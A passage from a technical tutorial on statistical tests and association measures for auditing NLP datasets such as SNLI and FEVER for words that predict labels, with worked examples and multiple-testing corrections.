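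The goodness-of-fit variant uses only the examples that contain the word and compares their labels with fixed base rates. When the auditor compares one label against all others, this test's X² is the square of the z-score, so it has the same faults. A common rule for both versions is that the expected counts should be at least 5. The invented table breaks this rule because one of its expected counts is 4.

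Dunning showed that X² can exaggerate the significance of rare events. He took a text of 31,777 words from the Union Bank of Switzerland and looked for pairs of neighbouring words that occurred together more often than chance would predict. When he ranked the pairs by X², almost all of those at the top occurred only once, such as "poultry farms" and "physicians' fees". If two words each occur once, side by side, their expected count as a pair is 1/31,777, and dividing by such a small number gives an X² of 31,777. Dunning judged the test valid for only 11 of the 2,693 pairs, and all 11 included "the".

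This problem is milder in a dataset audit because labels are far more common than individual words. If a label has a base rate of 1/3, a word that occurs once can have an X² of only about 2. If the base rate is 1%, X² can reach about 99, and a ranking by X² would again put chance co-occurrences near the top.

Dunning's alternative was the log-likelihood ratio, also known as G². It compares two explanations of the data. In one, examples with and without the word share a single label rate, and in the other, each group has its own. For each explanation, the auditor finds the rates that make the observed data most probable. The ratio of the first probability to the second is λ, and G² is −2 ln λ. For a contingency table, this comes to

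G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E),

where a cell with no observations contributes zero. The null hypothesis and the degrees of freedom are the same as for Pearson's test. In the invented dataset, G² is 8.90 and the halved p-value is 0.0014. Because the formula uses the logarithm of O/E, a tiny expected count has far less influence than it does on X². When Dunning ranked the Swiss pairs by G², the first three were "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year".

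G² also has problems with rare events. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, cites statistical work that found, contrary to Dunning's view, that X² is valid in smaller samples than G², and that both can be unreliable when expected counts fall below 5. Moore tested G² on 500,000 English sentences and their French translations, looking for words that tended to occur in matching sentences. The expected count was below 5 for 93% of the word pairs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. Moore used G² to estimate what share of the pairs above a given score were due to chance, and compared these estimates with exact ones. At the worst cut-off, the G² estimate was about an eighth of the correct share. This error is serious, but far smaller than those Dunning had found with the normal approximation.

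Moore also showed that G² equals 2N times the mutual information between the two events, where N is the sample size and mutual information measures how much knowing one event reveals about the other. If a dataset doubles in size and its proportions stay the same, G² doubles too. Like z and X², G² therefore measures the strength of the evidence more than the strength of the association.

### Fisher's exact test

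Fisher's exact test treats the totals of the contingency table as fixed. Suppose that there are N examples, of which K carry the label and n contain the word. Under the null hypothesis, the n examples are a random draw from the N, made without regard to the label. The probability that exactly k of them carry the label is

C(K, k) C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

and the one-sided p-value is the sum of these probabilities for k and every higher number. In the invented dataset, the auditor asks how often 12 hypotheses drawn at random from 600 would include at least nine of the 200 contradictions. The answer is 0.0035. The binomial test gave 0.0039 because it ignores the fact that every contradiction drawn leaves fewer for the next draw. The two results come closer together as the word's share of the dataset shrinks.

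The test needs no minimum count or estimate of the base rate, although it still assumes that the examples are independent. Researchers used to avoid it for large samples because the factorials are so large. Moore solved this problem by using logarithms of factorials and calculating each probability from the previous one. On the 500,000 sentence pairs, the exact calculation took 66.7 minutes and the calculation based on G² took 57.4 minutes. Moore concluded that there was no reason to use the approximation.

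Exact tests tend to be conservative with small counts. If a word occurs in five examples and the base rate is 1/3, four examples with the label give a p-value of 0.045, and five give 0.004. An auditor using a significance level of 0.01 therefore flags the word only if all five examples carry the label. The actual false alarm rate for such words is 0.4% instead of 1%. The test is also more likely to miss a real association, although five examples would be weak evidence in any case.

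For tables with more than two labels, listing every possible outcome can take too long. A Monte Carlo version of the test instead generates many random tables with the same totals and counts how often they are at least as extreme as the real one. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in the output of language models, uses this version to test whether pairs of attributes are associated, because its samples were often too small for the chi-squared test. The Monte Carlo test was also more robust in experiments on simulated data.

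### A frequent word and a rare word

The table shows the results of all five tests for two words from SNLI. The calculation for "nobody" uses counts from Serrano and colleagues and assumes that a third of the 549,367 examples are contradictions. The calculation for "opposing" uses Poliak and colleagues' list, where all five occurrences of the word are in entailments. It assumes 9,999 hypotheses, a third under each label, but any large total would give almost the same result. All p-values are one-sided.

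| Test | "nobody" (2,368 of 2,381) | "opposing" (5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| z-test | z = 68.4, p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰¹⁹ | z = 3.16, p = 0.0008 |
| Pearson's chi-squared | X² = 4,705, p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰²⁴ | X² = 10.0, p = 0.0008 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | G² = 5,073, p ≈ 10⁻¹¹⁰⁴ | G² = 11.0, p = 0.0005 |
| Exact binomial | p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁸ | p = 0.0041 |
| Fisher's exact | p ≈ 10⁻¹¹⁰² | p = 0.0041 |

The p-values for "nobody" differ by a factor of more than 10⁸⁰, but this does not affect any decision. Most software would print them all as zero because ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent such small numbers. An auditor who wants to rank the most significant words therefore has to calculate the logarithm of each p-value.

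For "opposing", the z-test and Pearson's test give a p-value about a fifth of the exact one, and G² gives about a ninth. At a significance level of 0.001, all three would find the association significant, but neither exact test would. G² is less accurate than Pearson's test here, although it was much more accurate on the Swiss text. Dunning's expected counts were a few hundred-thousandths, which inflate X² far more than G². The expected count for "opposing" is 1.7, and G² doesn't have that advantage at this level.

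Even the exact p-value overstates the evidence that "opposing" is associated with a label, because Poliak and colleagues listed the word for having one of the highest values of p(l|w) in the vocabulary. Among thousands of rare words, some will occur five times under the same label by chance, so an auditor has to correct for the number of words tested.

### A chi-squared test on common subjects and verbs

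Nguyen used Pearson's test to explain why classifiers predict SNLI labels so well from the hypotheses alone. Nguyen first used a set of rules to extract the main subject and main verb of each hypothesis, then compared the label distribution for each of the five most common subjects and five most common verbs with the distribution in the whole dataset. With three labels, this goodness-of-fit test has two degrees of freedom.

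With two degrees of freedom, the p-value has a simple formula, p = exp(−χ²/2), so readers can work backwards from a published p-value to the test statistic. For "man" as the subject, p was 6 × 10⁻⁹, which means that χ² was about 37.9. The statistic is also equal to nw², where n is the number of hypotheses with the word and w is a measure of effect size:

w = √(Σ (p − p0)²/p0), summed over the labels.

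The label shares for "man" give a w of 0.04, which implies that "man" is the subject of about 20,500 hypotheses. For "sitting" as the main verb, w is 0.48. A word as strongly associated with the label as "sitting" would reach the same p-value as "man" with only about 160 hypotheses. If "man" had been the subject of 1,000 hypotheses with the same label shares, its p-value would have been about 0.4.

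Nguyen concludes that the tested words are clearly associated with the labels, and that this helps explain the success of hypothesis-only classifiers. This conclusion is convincing for "sitting" but not for "man", whose association is too weak to explain much of a classifier's accuracy.

Nguyen chose the ten words because they were common, so the test would miss any rarer word with a much stronger association. Nguyen did not correct for testing ten words, but this is a minor omission because the p-value for "man" would still be far below any usual threshold if multiplied by ten.

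Nguyen then tried to reduce the bias through automated data augmentation, which adds altered versions of existing examples to the training data. The accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 69.37% to 68.23%, still about twice the accuracy of always guessing the same label. Nguyen acknowledges that the augmentation did not use the results of the statistical tests, so we cannot tell from the small drop whether targeting the flagged words would have worked better.

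### Choosing a test

For most audits, the best default is a one-sided Fisher's exact test on each word, using the number of examples that contain it and the label totals of the dataset. The test works for both rare and common words, and computers are now fast enough to run it. If the dataset's design fixes the base rate, the binomial test is simpler and gives almost the same result for words that occur in a small share of the examples.

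The z-test is useful for a first look at a large vocabulary, provided that np0(1 − p0) is above 5. An auditor who uses it should recheck words near the threshold with an exact test, especially if the threshold is very strict. To test all the labels at once, Pearson's test is adequate when every expected count is at least 5, and the Monte Carlo version of Fisher's test can be used otherwise. A significant result from either test shows only that the labels are unevenly distributed, so the auditor still has to compare the observed and expected counts to see which label the word is associated with.

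## Measuring how strong an association is

Sorting words by p-value or z-score favours common words, so ranking them by strength of association requires an effect measure, which estimates the size of the association itself. Gries and Durrant's *Analyzing co-occurrence data*, an overview of how linguists measure the association between words, cites surveys covering more than 80 such measures. Dataset audits use only a handful, but even these rank different words first.

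### Conditional label probability with a cut-off

The simplest measure is the conditional label probability,

p(l|w) = count(w, l)/count(w).

The conditional probability p(l | w) is the accuracy of a rule that assigns label l to every text containing the word w. It ignores frequency, so a word that occurs once always scores 1 for some label, and an unfiltered list starts with hundreds of such words. Poliak and colleagues therefore required at least five occurrences, kept the ten highest-scoring words for each label, and sorted those ten by frequency.

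A cut-off removes the worst cases, but words just above it then fill the top of the list. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) illustrate this in *Fightin' Words*, a study of how political parties differ in their vocabulary, with a published ranking of baby names by the mother's education. The ranking included only names with at least ten bearers, and they suspect that the top names, such as Lucienne and Dov, had few more than ten. Poliak and colleagues' entailment list for SNLI shows the same pattern. Six of its ten words occur seven times or fewer. Five of those six appear in entailment examples six times out of seven, and chance alone would produce a share this high for about one in 146 words of that frequency.

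The measure also takes no account of the base rate.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) divides by the base rate and takes the logarithm:

PMI(w, l) = ln(p(l|w)/p(l)).

Pointwise mutual information is zero when the word and the label are unrelated, and negative when they occur together less often than expected by chance. For a label with a base rate of 1/3, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10. Linguists often use base-2 logarithms, which make every score 1.44 times as large.

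Dividing by the base rate does not solve the problem with rare words, because the base rate is the same for every word within a label, so PMI ranks words in the same order as p(l|w). Gries and Durrant note that PMI tends to return rare pairs that almost always occur together, such as proper names. PMI is also hard to compare between labels. A word that raises the probability of toxicity from 1% to 3% has a PMI of 1.10, the same as a word that raises the probability of contradiction from 1/3 to certainty, but only the second word would let a classifier predict the label reliably.

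Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by smoothing. They added 100 to the raw counts, which amounts to pretending that each word had occurred another 100 times under every label. For a word with n occurrences, k of them under the label in question, and three equally common labels, PMI becomes

ln(3(k + 100)/(n + 300)).

Smoothing lowers the PMI of a word that occurs five times, always under one label, from 1.10 to 0.03. With 100 occurrences under one label, the smoothed PMI is 0.41, and with 2,000 it is 1.01. The smoothing constant therefore determines how often a word must occur before it can rank high, and its effect depends on the size of the dataset. If 2% of hypotheses contain a word and 90% of those are contradictions, the word's smoothed PMI with contradiction is 0.98 in a dataset of 550,000 pairs but only 0.25 in one of 3,000.

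Anyone who compares datasets by PMI should first cut them to the same size. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) did this with about 3,000 training examples from each NLI dataset. Under the usual instructions, workers produced words similar to those in MultiNLI, with many negations and adverbs marking neutral and contradiction. The associations were weaker when workers started from automatically matched sentence pairs instead. According to the study, this may be a side effect of another artifact, since the sentences in each pair share many words.

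Another variant, normalised PMI, divides PMI by −ln p(w, l), so that it reaches 1 only if the word and the label never occur apart. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset of claims for a system to check against text and tables, monitored normalised PMI throughout annotation and found no strong link between the words of a claim and the verdict. This is limited evidence, because a phrase can have a low normalised PMI even if it occurs with only one label. In SNLI, the phrase "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, but its normalised PMI is 0.19 because about 99% of contradictions do not contain it. A *FEVEROUS* classifier that saw only the claims provides better evidence, since its accuracy was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for always guessing the same verdict.

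### Local mutual information and its log-frequency version

Local mutual information (LMI) weights PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · ln(p(l|w)/p(l)).

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, adopted LMI from Stefan Evert's work on word pairs because p(l|w) favours rare phrases. They applied it to FEVER, a dataset of claims labelled by whether evidence supports them, refutes them or leaves them undecided. Annotators had made many of the false claims by altering true ones. Of the ten bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) with the highest LMI for refuted claims, nine are negative or limiting phrases, such as "did not", "failed to" and "only ever". The exception is "to be", whose p(l|w) is only 0.50. It ranks above "unable to", whose p(l|w) is 0.88, because it is several times as common.

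LMI is closely related to the log-likelihood ratio, G². If N is the number of examples, N × LMI equals O ln(O/E) for the contingency table cell that counts examples with both the word and the label, and G² is twice the sum of these terms over all the table's cells. Unlike G², LMI doesn't grow when a dataset doubles in size with the same proportions.

*FaVIQ* (2021), which turned questions from people seeking information into claims, uses LMI to compare datasets. It reports much lower scores for its claims than for those in FEVER and two other fact-checking datasets, and concludes that its claims contain less lexical bias. Such comparisons depend on how phrases are counted. Schuster and colleagues divide by the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset, so adding neutral words to every claim lowers the LMI of "did not" even though the phrase predicts the label as well as before. A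 dataset with longer claims would therefore look less biased than it is.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, needed a list of phrases around which to build new training examples, and found that LMI filled the list with phrases like "in the" and "on the". Log-frequency LMI replaces the joint frequency with its logarithm:

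LF-LMI(w, l) = ln(count(w, l)) · ln(p(l|w)/p(l)).

Of the 15 bigrams with the highest LMI for SNLI's contradiction label, five have a p(l|w) below 0.5, and only one contains an explicit negation. When bigrams are ranked by log-frequency LMI instead, all of the top 15 have a p(l|w) of at least 0.83, and five contain a negation.

Román Jaimes describes the phrases that disappear as noise, but this is not always fair. For the neutral label, "for a" ranks first on the LMI list. It occurs 7,685 times, 68% of them neutral, and fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose. "Tall human" ranks first on the log-frequency list because it is always neutral, but it occurs only 587 times. "For a" appears in about 2,660 more neutral hypotheses than chance would predict, compared with about 390 for "tall human".

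The logarithm also makes the ranking depend on the size of the dataset. As a dataset grows, differences in frequency matter less and the ranking approaches that of PMI. In a small sample, common phrases rank higher. In SNLI, "nobody has" scores 6.4 and "in the" scores 2.2. In a random sample of about 3,200 SNLI pairs, "nobody has" would occur about twice and score 0.8, below "in the" at 1.0.

### Five phrases from SNLI

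The table compares four measures on five bigrams, using Román Jaimes's counts for contradiction in SNLI's training data. The calculation assumes a base rate of 1/3 and uses natural logarithms. The table gives LMI multiplied by the size of the dataset, as Román Jaimes does. The published shares have only two decimals, so the scores differ from the published ones by up to 7%, but the order is the same.

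| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | LMI (× dataset size) | Log-frequency LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the" | 33,127 | 0.42 | 0.23 | **3,216** | 2.2 | 33.5 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 3,046 | 7.7 | **68.3** |
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 1,960 | **8.2** | 59.7 |
| "nobody has" | 340 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 374 | 6.4 | 26.1 |
| "man is" | 56,721 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 1,572 | 0.8 | 13.5 |

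PMI and p(l|w) are suited to finding phrases that a classifier could use as near-certain rules. The two "nobody" phrases tie for first place because every training hypothesis that contains either one is labelled a contradiction. One phrase is five times as common as the other, but PMI does not reflect this difference. Log-frequency LMI and add-100 smoothing both rank the more common phrase higher, and they put all five phrases in the same order.

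LMI is more useful for finding the phrases that skew the labels of the most examples. "In the" occurs in about 2,870 more contradictions than it would at the base rate, compared with 1,970 for "is sleeping" and 1,190 for "nobody is". It is a poor predictor of any single hypothesis's label because its association with contradiction is slight, but it occurs in a great many hypotheses. Some of this association may come from longer phrases, because "sleeping in" and "swimming in" are both strongly associated with contradiction.

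The z-score ranks the phrases by how unlikely their counts would be by chance, and "is sleeping" comes first. It is a less reliable sign of contradiction than "nobody is", but it occurs twice as often. All five phrases are far beyond any significance threshold, so the order of their z-scores has little practical meaning. A phrase that occurred just 91 times, always in contradictions, would have the same z-score as "man is".

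### The case against PMI, and against z

Gardner and colleagues proposed their z-test partly as a replacement for PMI. They objected that a strict ranking by PMI returns words that occur only once, so researchers choose an arbitrary cut-off and print each word's frequency beside its score. On a plot of p(l|w) against frequency, a PMI threshold is a horizontal line, whereas the threshold for statistical significance falls as frequency rises. A PMI threshold high enough to exclude rare words associated with a label by chance also excludes many common words with moderate but well-supported associations.

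This is a good argument for using a test to choose which words to list, but it does not show that they should be ranked by z, which mixes strength with frequency. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the words with the highest z-scores are often very frequent ones with slight deviations. They argue that these words still deserve attention because models respond to them too, but that claim needs its own test. They also grant that PMI helps explain which features a model might adopt as fixed rules.

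Linguists who study word pairs have had the same dispute. Gries and Durrant describe a reanalysis of 19 tests of how well foreign learners knew English word combinations. Raw frequency and the t-score, which favours common pairs, predicted the learners' knowledge much better than mutual information did. An earlier study measured how quickly and accurately people processed such phrases. Frequency predicted the results for learners, whereas mutual information predicted them for native speakers. Gries and Durrant conclude that no measure is best in an absolute sense.

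### Odds ratios and confidence intervals

None of the measures so far comes with a statement of its own uncertainty. The odds ratio does so easily. For a contingency table with a and b examples containing the word (with and without the label) and c and d examples lacking it, the odds ratio is

OR = (a/b)/(c/d) = ad/(bc).

A value of 1 means no association. The logarithm of the odds ratio has a standard error of approximately

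√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d),

so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm. In the invented dataset of 600 hypotheses, "nobody" has an odds ratio of (9 × 397)/(3 × 191), or 6.2. The standard error is 0.67, which gives an interval from 1.7 to 23. The association is probably real, but with 12 examples its strength could be almost anything from slight to overwhelming.

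The odds ratio is better suited than p(l|w) and PMI to comparing datasets with different base rates. If the makers of a dataset double the number of contradictions by sampling more of the same kind, p(l|w) changes for every word, while the odds ratio stays the same on average.

However, ranking words by odds ratio favours rare words as much as PMI does. Monroe and colleagues compared Democrats' and Republicans' speeches on abortion in the US Senate of 1999–2000. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the ratio for "April", a less informative word, was higher at 7.4. If a cell is zero, the ratio is infinite or zero. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every cell. For "nobody is" in SNLI, this gives an odds ratio of about 7,200 (interval 450 to 115,000), and for "nobody has" about 1,400 (interval 85 to 22,000). These point estimates mean little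 because they depend heavily on the 0.5.

Sorting words by the lower end of the interval avoids most of these problems. "Nobody is" then comes first with 450, followed by "nobody has" with 85, "is sleeping" with 11.4, "in the" with 1.45 and "man is" with 1.12. A rare word can still rank high, but only if its counts rule out a weak association. The auditor picked the most extreme words out of thousands, which makes the estimates for those words too high on average, and the intervals do not correct for this.

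### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues developed a more elaborate remedy for rare words. Their method compares the words of two groups of texts, which in an audit would be the texts with a given label and all the others. Let y₁ be the number of times a word occurs in the first group and n₁ the total number of words there, with y₂ and n₂ for the second group. Without any correction, the log-odds ratio of the word is

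ln(y₁/(n₁ − y₁)) − ln(y₂/(n₂ − y₂)).

The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a statement of what the analyst expects before seeing the counts. If the words in each group are independent draws from an unknown distribution over the vocabulary, the convenient choice is a Dirichlet prior, because its effect is simply to add imaginary occurrences to the real ones. With α added occurrences of the word and α₀ of all words together, the estimate becomes

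δ = ln((y₁ + α)/(n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)) − ln((y₂ + α)/(n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)).

An uninformative prior gives every word the same small α. An informative prior sets each word's α to α₀ times the word's share of some background text, so "the" gets many imaginary occurrences and "nobody" gets few. The prior adds the same number of imaginary occurrences of a word to both groups, which pulls the word's δ toward zero unless the real counts outweigh the imaginary ones.

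The variance follows from a short approximation. When a word makes up a small share of a long text, the variance of its count is roughly equal to the count itself. A small change in a count y changes ln y by that change divided by y, so the variance of ln y is about y/y², or 1/y. The denominators inside the logarithms are so large that their variance hardly matters. Because the two groups are independent, their variances add up:

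σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α).

Monroe and colleagues rank words by the z-score ζ = δ/σ, where δ is the log-odds ratio and σ is its standard error. In the Senate speeches, the plain log-odds ratio put obscure words such as "bankruptcy" at the top. Dividing by σ raised the rank of "woman" and "baby" but also left "the" and "of" in the Republican top 20. Adding an informative prior drawn from Senate speeches on all topics replaced "the" and "of" with words like "infant", "alive" and "brutal".

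The method can underrate words that occur under only one label, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to find. Suppose that SNLI's contradictions contain 1.2 million bigrams and the other hypotheses 2.4 million, and that the prior adds 36,000 occurrences to each group in proportion to the bigrams' overall frequencies. Then ζ is 53 for "is sleeping", 33 for "in the" and only 22 for "nobody is". Since "nobody is" never occurs outside contradictions, its count in the other hypotheses is just the 18 occurrences added by the prior, and the resulting 1/18 term dominates the variance. With a prior ten times as large, "nobody is" would score 38 and overtake "in the", at 30. The choice of α₀ can therefore change the ranking, and Monroe and colleagues also note that ζ has no natural cutoff for the list. The method is better at describing how the vocabulary of two labels differs than at finding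 words that almost guarantee a label.

### Coverage

Coverage, p(w|l), is the share of a label's examples that contain the word. It can be low even when p(l|w), the share of examples containing the word that have the label, is high. In Gries and Durrant's example, from a sample of British English, 80 of the 99 uses of the verb "regard" had the form "regard X as Y", but "regard" accounted for only 80 of the 687 uses of the "[verb] X as Y" construction. PMI, G² and the odds ratio are symmetric, so they cannot distinguish p(w|l) from p(l|w).

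In SNLI, about 1% of contradictions contain "nobody is" and 0.2% contain "nobody has", compared with 2% for "is sleeping", 8% for "in the" and 11% for "man is". This share, called coverage, doesn't measure association, since a common phrase like "man is" can appear often in a class without being strongly associated with it. But coverage does limit how many examples a word can help a model classify. Gururangan and colleagues reported it alongside PMI and observed that even the words most strongly associated with a class were not very frequent. They took this to mean that workers used many different tricks to write their hypotheses.

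For that reason, the coverage of a whole list matters more than that of any one word. Poliak and colleagues plotted how many sentences contain at least one word whose p(l|w) reaches a threshold, as that threshold rises. In SNLI the number fell gradually. In DPR, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, it dropped sharply just above 0.5, the base rate for its two labels, and a hypothesis-only classifier did no better than always guessing the same label. This kind of plot needs a minimum word frequency, because a word that occurs in only one sentence has a p(l|w) of 1, so that sentence would be counted at every threshold.

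*AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset that rewrote real questions as claims, combined LMI with coverage. It found that, among bigrams with more than 50 occurrences, the most skewed affected less than 2% of the dataset's examples. This percentage is easier to interpret than an LMI score because it is an upper limit on the share of labels a model could predict from those bigrams.

A dataset with low coverage can still contain other clues. FN+, another of Poliak and colleagues' datasets, has few common words with a high p(l|w), yet the hypothesis-only classifier reached 61% accuracy, where always guessing the most common label gets 57%. The hypotheses in FN+ came from automatically swapping words, which often broke the grammar when the new word was wrong. Among sampled hypotheses that the classifier labeled correctly, 20% of the "not entailed" ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of the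 "entailed" ones.

### What to report for each word

For every word it flags, an audit should report how many examples contain the word and how many of those carry the label, along with the same totals for the whole dataset. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from these counts, except the log-odds with a Dirichlet prior, which also needs word totals and the prior. Readers can't check a list of PMI or LMI scores without the counts, particularly if the audit leaves out the smoothing constant, the base of the logarithm or the cut-off.

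Beside the counts, the audit should report p(l|w) with the base rate, the odds ratio with its confidence interval, the coverage, and the p-value corrected for the number of tests. The auditor can use the corrected p-value to decide which words to list, then rank them by the lower confidence limit of the odds ratio to find near-certain rules, or by the number of examples above that expected at the base rate to find where most of the skew lies. The entry for "nobody is" would show 1,784 occurrences, all in contradictions, against a base rate of 33%; an odds ratio of at least 450; coverage of 1%; and about 1,190 more contradictions than expected.

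## Correcting for thousands of tests

At a significance level of 0.01, chance could flag about 280 of SNLI's 28,000 words for a single label, and testing all three labels could produce about 840 false alarms. These words could look convincing because they would have the most lopsided counts, and people can explain why almost any word might go with the contradiction label. Auditors therefore make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The corrections differ in which kind of error they limit and how many real associations they miss.

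### The family of tests

A family is the set of tests that one correction covers. It should include every test whose result the auditor would have reported if it had been significant. With 28,000 words and three labels, the family has 84,000 tests. It stays that size even if the auditor tests each word only for the label it occurs with most often, because the auditor has to look at all three labels to find that one. If the auditor also tests pairs of words, each pair adds three tests.

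Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level by 28,000, the number of words. Each word had a z-score for each of the three labels, so dividing by 84,000 would have been more accurate, but the difference is small.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests m. This limits the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, each of those m₀ has a probability of at most α/m of causing a false alarm. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the familywise error rate is at most m₀α/m, which is never more than α. This holds even if the tests depend on each other.

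For 28,000 tests at a level of 0.01, a word needs a one-sided z-score of about 4.96 to be significant. For 84,000 tests, it needs a p-value below 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or a z-score of about 5.17. If a label has a base rate of 1/3, a word with 1,000 occurrences is significant without a correction when 36.8% of those occurrences have the label. The required share rises to 40.7% when correcting for 28,000 tests and 41.0% for 84,000. Tripling the number of tests barely changes the required share because the tail of the normal distribution falls off steeply.

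Gardner and colleagues' description of their Bonferroni threshold as very conservative is only partly true. If 28,000 independent tests all had true null hypotheses and continuous p-values, the familywise error rate would be 0.00995, almost exactly the intended 0.01. The correction becomes too strict when many of the null hypotheses are false, when the tests tend to produce false positives together, or when many words are too rare to reach the threshold. All three apply to SNLI to some extent. The larger problem, however, is that the correction aims to prevent even one false positive, which an auditor rarely needs.

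Holm's method gives the same guarantee and flags at least as many words. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on, flagging words until a p-value exceeds its threshold. In a large vocabulary, the gain is slight. After the auditor has flagged 2,000 of 28,000 words, the required z-score has fallen only from 4.96 to 4.94. Hemerik's textbook *Multiple Testing* (2026) applies both methods to 4,088 genes that might affect how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces, and each method flags 53.

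### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the associations declared significant. If no associations are declared significant, the share counts as zero. The auditor chooses a level q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the p-value in position i with the threshold iq/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags it along with all those before it.

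The table applies this to ten invented p-values at a level of 0.05, with Holm's thresholds for comparison. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 throughout.

| Position | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0053 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
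| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0900 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.3100 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5500 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8200 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, six of the results would be significant. Bonferroni keeps two, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the fourth result, even though its p-value is slightly above its own threshold, because the fifth p-value is below its threshold.

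For each possible cut-off, the procedure estimates the share of flagged results that are false alarms. If the auditor flags every p-value up to 0.024, ten tests should produce at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false alarms on average. This cut-off flags five results, so the estimated share is 0.24/5, or 4.8%, which is within the 5% limit. At the next p-value, 0.041, the estimate is 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which is too high. Software often prints these estimates as "adjusted p-values", which the auditor can compare directly with the limit q.

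The cut-off therefore depends on how many associations there are to find. If the procedure flags 4,200 of the 84,000 tests in SNLI at a level of 0.01, the cut-off is 0.01 × 4,200/84,000 = 0.0005, or a z-score of 3.29 instead of Bonferroni's 5.17. On average, at most about 42 of the flagged associations would be false alarms.

The choice of family, meaning which tests are corrected together, also tends to matter less for Benjamini-Hochberg than for Bonferroni. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) discusses a study of children exposed to low levels of lead, with 35 outcomes divided into three groups. A method that limits the familywise error rate finds six significant outcomes if it corrects each group separately but only two if it corrects all 35 together. Benjamini-Hochberg finds nine either way. An auditor will usually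 get much the same list of words by running the procedure once per label as by running it on all the labels at once.

### When most words are associated with a label

The false discovery rate of the procedure is at most π₀q, where π₀ is the share of null hypotheses that are true. At least a third of the 84,000 null hypotheses are true, even if every word in the vocabulary is associated with some label. In a one-sided test, the null hypothesis is that the label is no more common with the word than without it. A word's three label shares add up to 1, as do the three base rates, so the shares cannot all exceed their base rates, and at least one of the word's three null hypotheses is true. If every word favoured exactly one label, two thirds of the null hypotheses would be true, and a level of 5% would guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 3.3%.

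In such a dataset, the procedure corrects very little. If it flags 28,000 of the 84,000 tests at a level of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.017, not far from the uncorrected 0.05. This is reasonable, because fewer true null hypotheses can produce false alarms. But the list would include much of the vocabulary, and most of the associations could be as slight as that of "man" with contradiction. The auditor would need an effect measure to find the words that matter. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* describes refinements that estimate π₀ from the data and use it to relax the cut-off, but these are of little use to an auditor whose list is already too long.

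The guarantee applies only to the list as a whole. A list of 2,000 associations at a level of 5% may contain 100 false alarms, and these will mostly be among the weaker results. If an auditor picks 100 rare words from the list because they look interesting, all 100 could be false alarms. Hemerik makes the same point about the top of a list. The top five results are probably more reliable than the rest, but they have no separate guarantee.

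### Words that occur together

Words in the same sentence share its label, so their tests are not independent. If neither of two words is associated with the label, the correlation between their z-scores is about n₁₂/√(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples containing each word and n₁₂ is the number containing both. Two words that each occur in 1,000 hypotheses, and occur together in 50 of them, have a correlation of only 0.05. In SNLI, about three quarters of the occurrences of "nobody" are in the phrase "nobody is", so the correlation between the word and the phrase would be 0.87.

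Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, it is enough that no statistic with a true null hypothesis has a negative correlation with any other. Tests of words break this condition because an example labelled contradiction cannot also be labelled neutral. When three labels are equally common, a word's z-scores for any two of them have a correlation of −0.5.

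For cases like this, Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a stricter version that holds under any dependence between the tests. It replaces q with q/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m). For 84,000 tests, the divisor is 11.9, so a level of 0.01 becomes 0.00084. For the ten invented p-values, the divisor is 2.9 and only the first result remains significant, one fewer than with Bonferroni.

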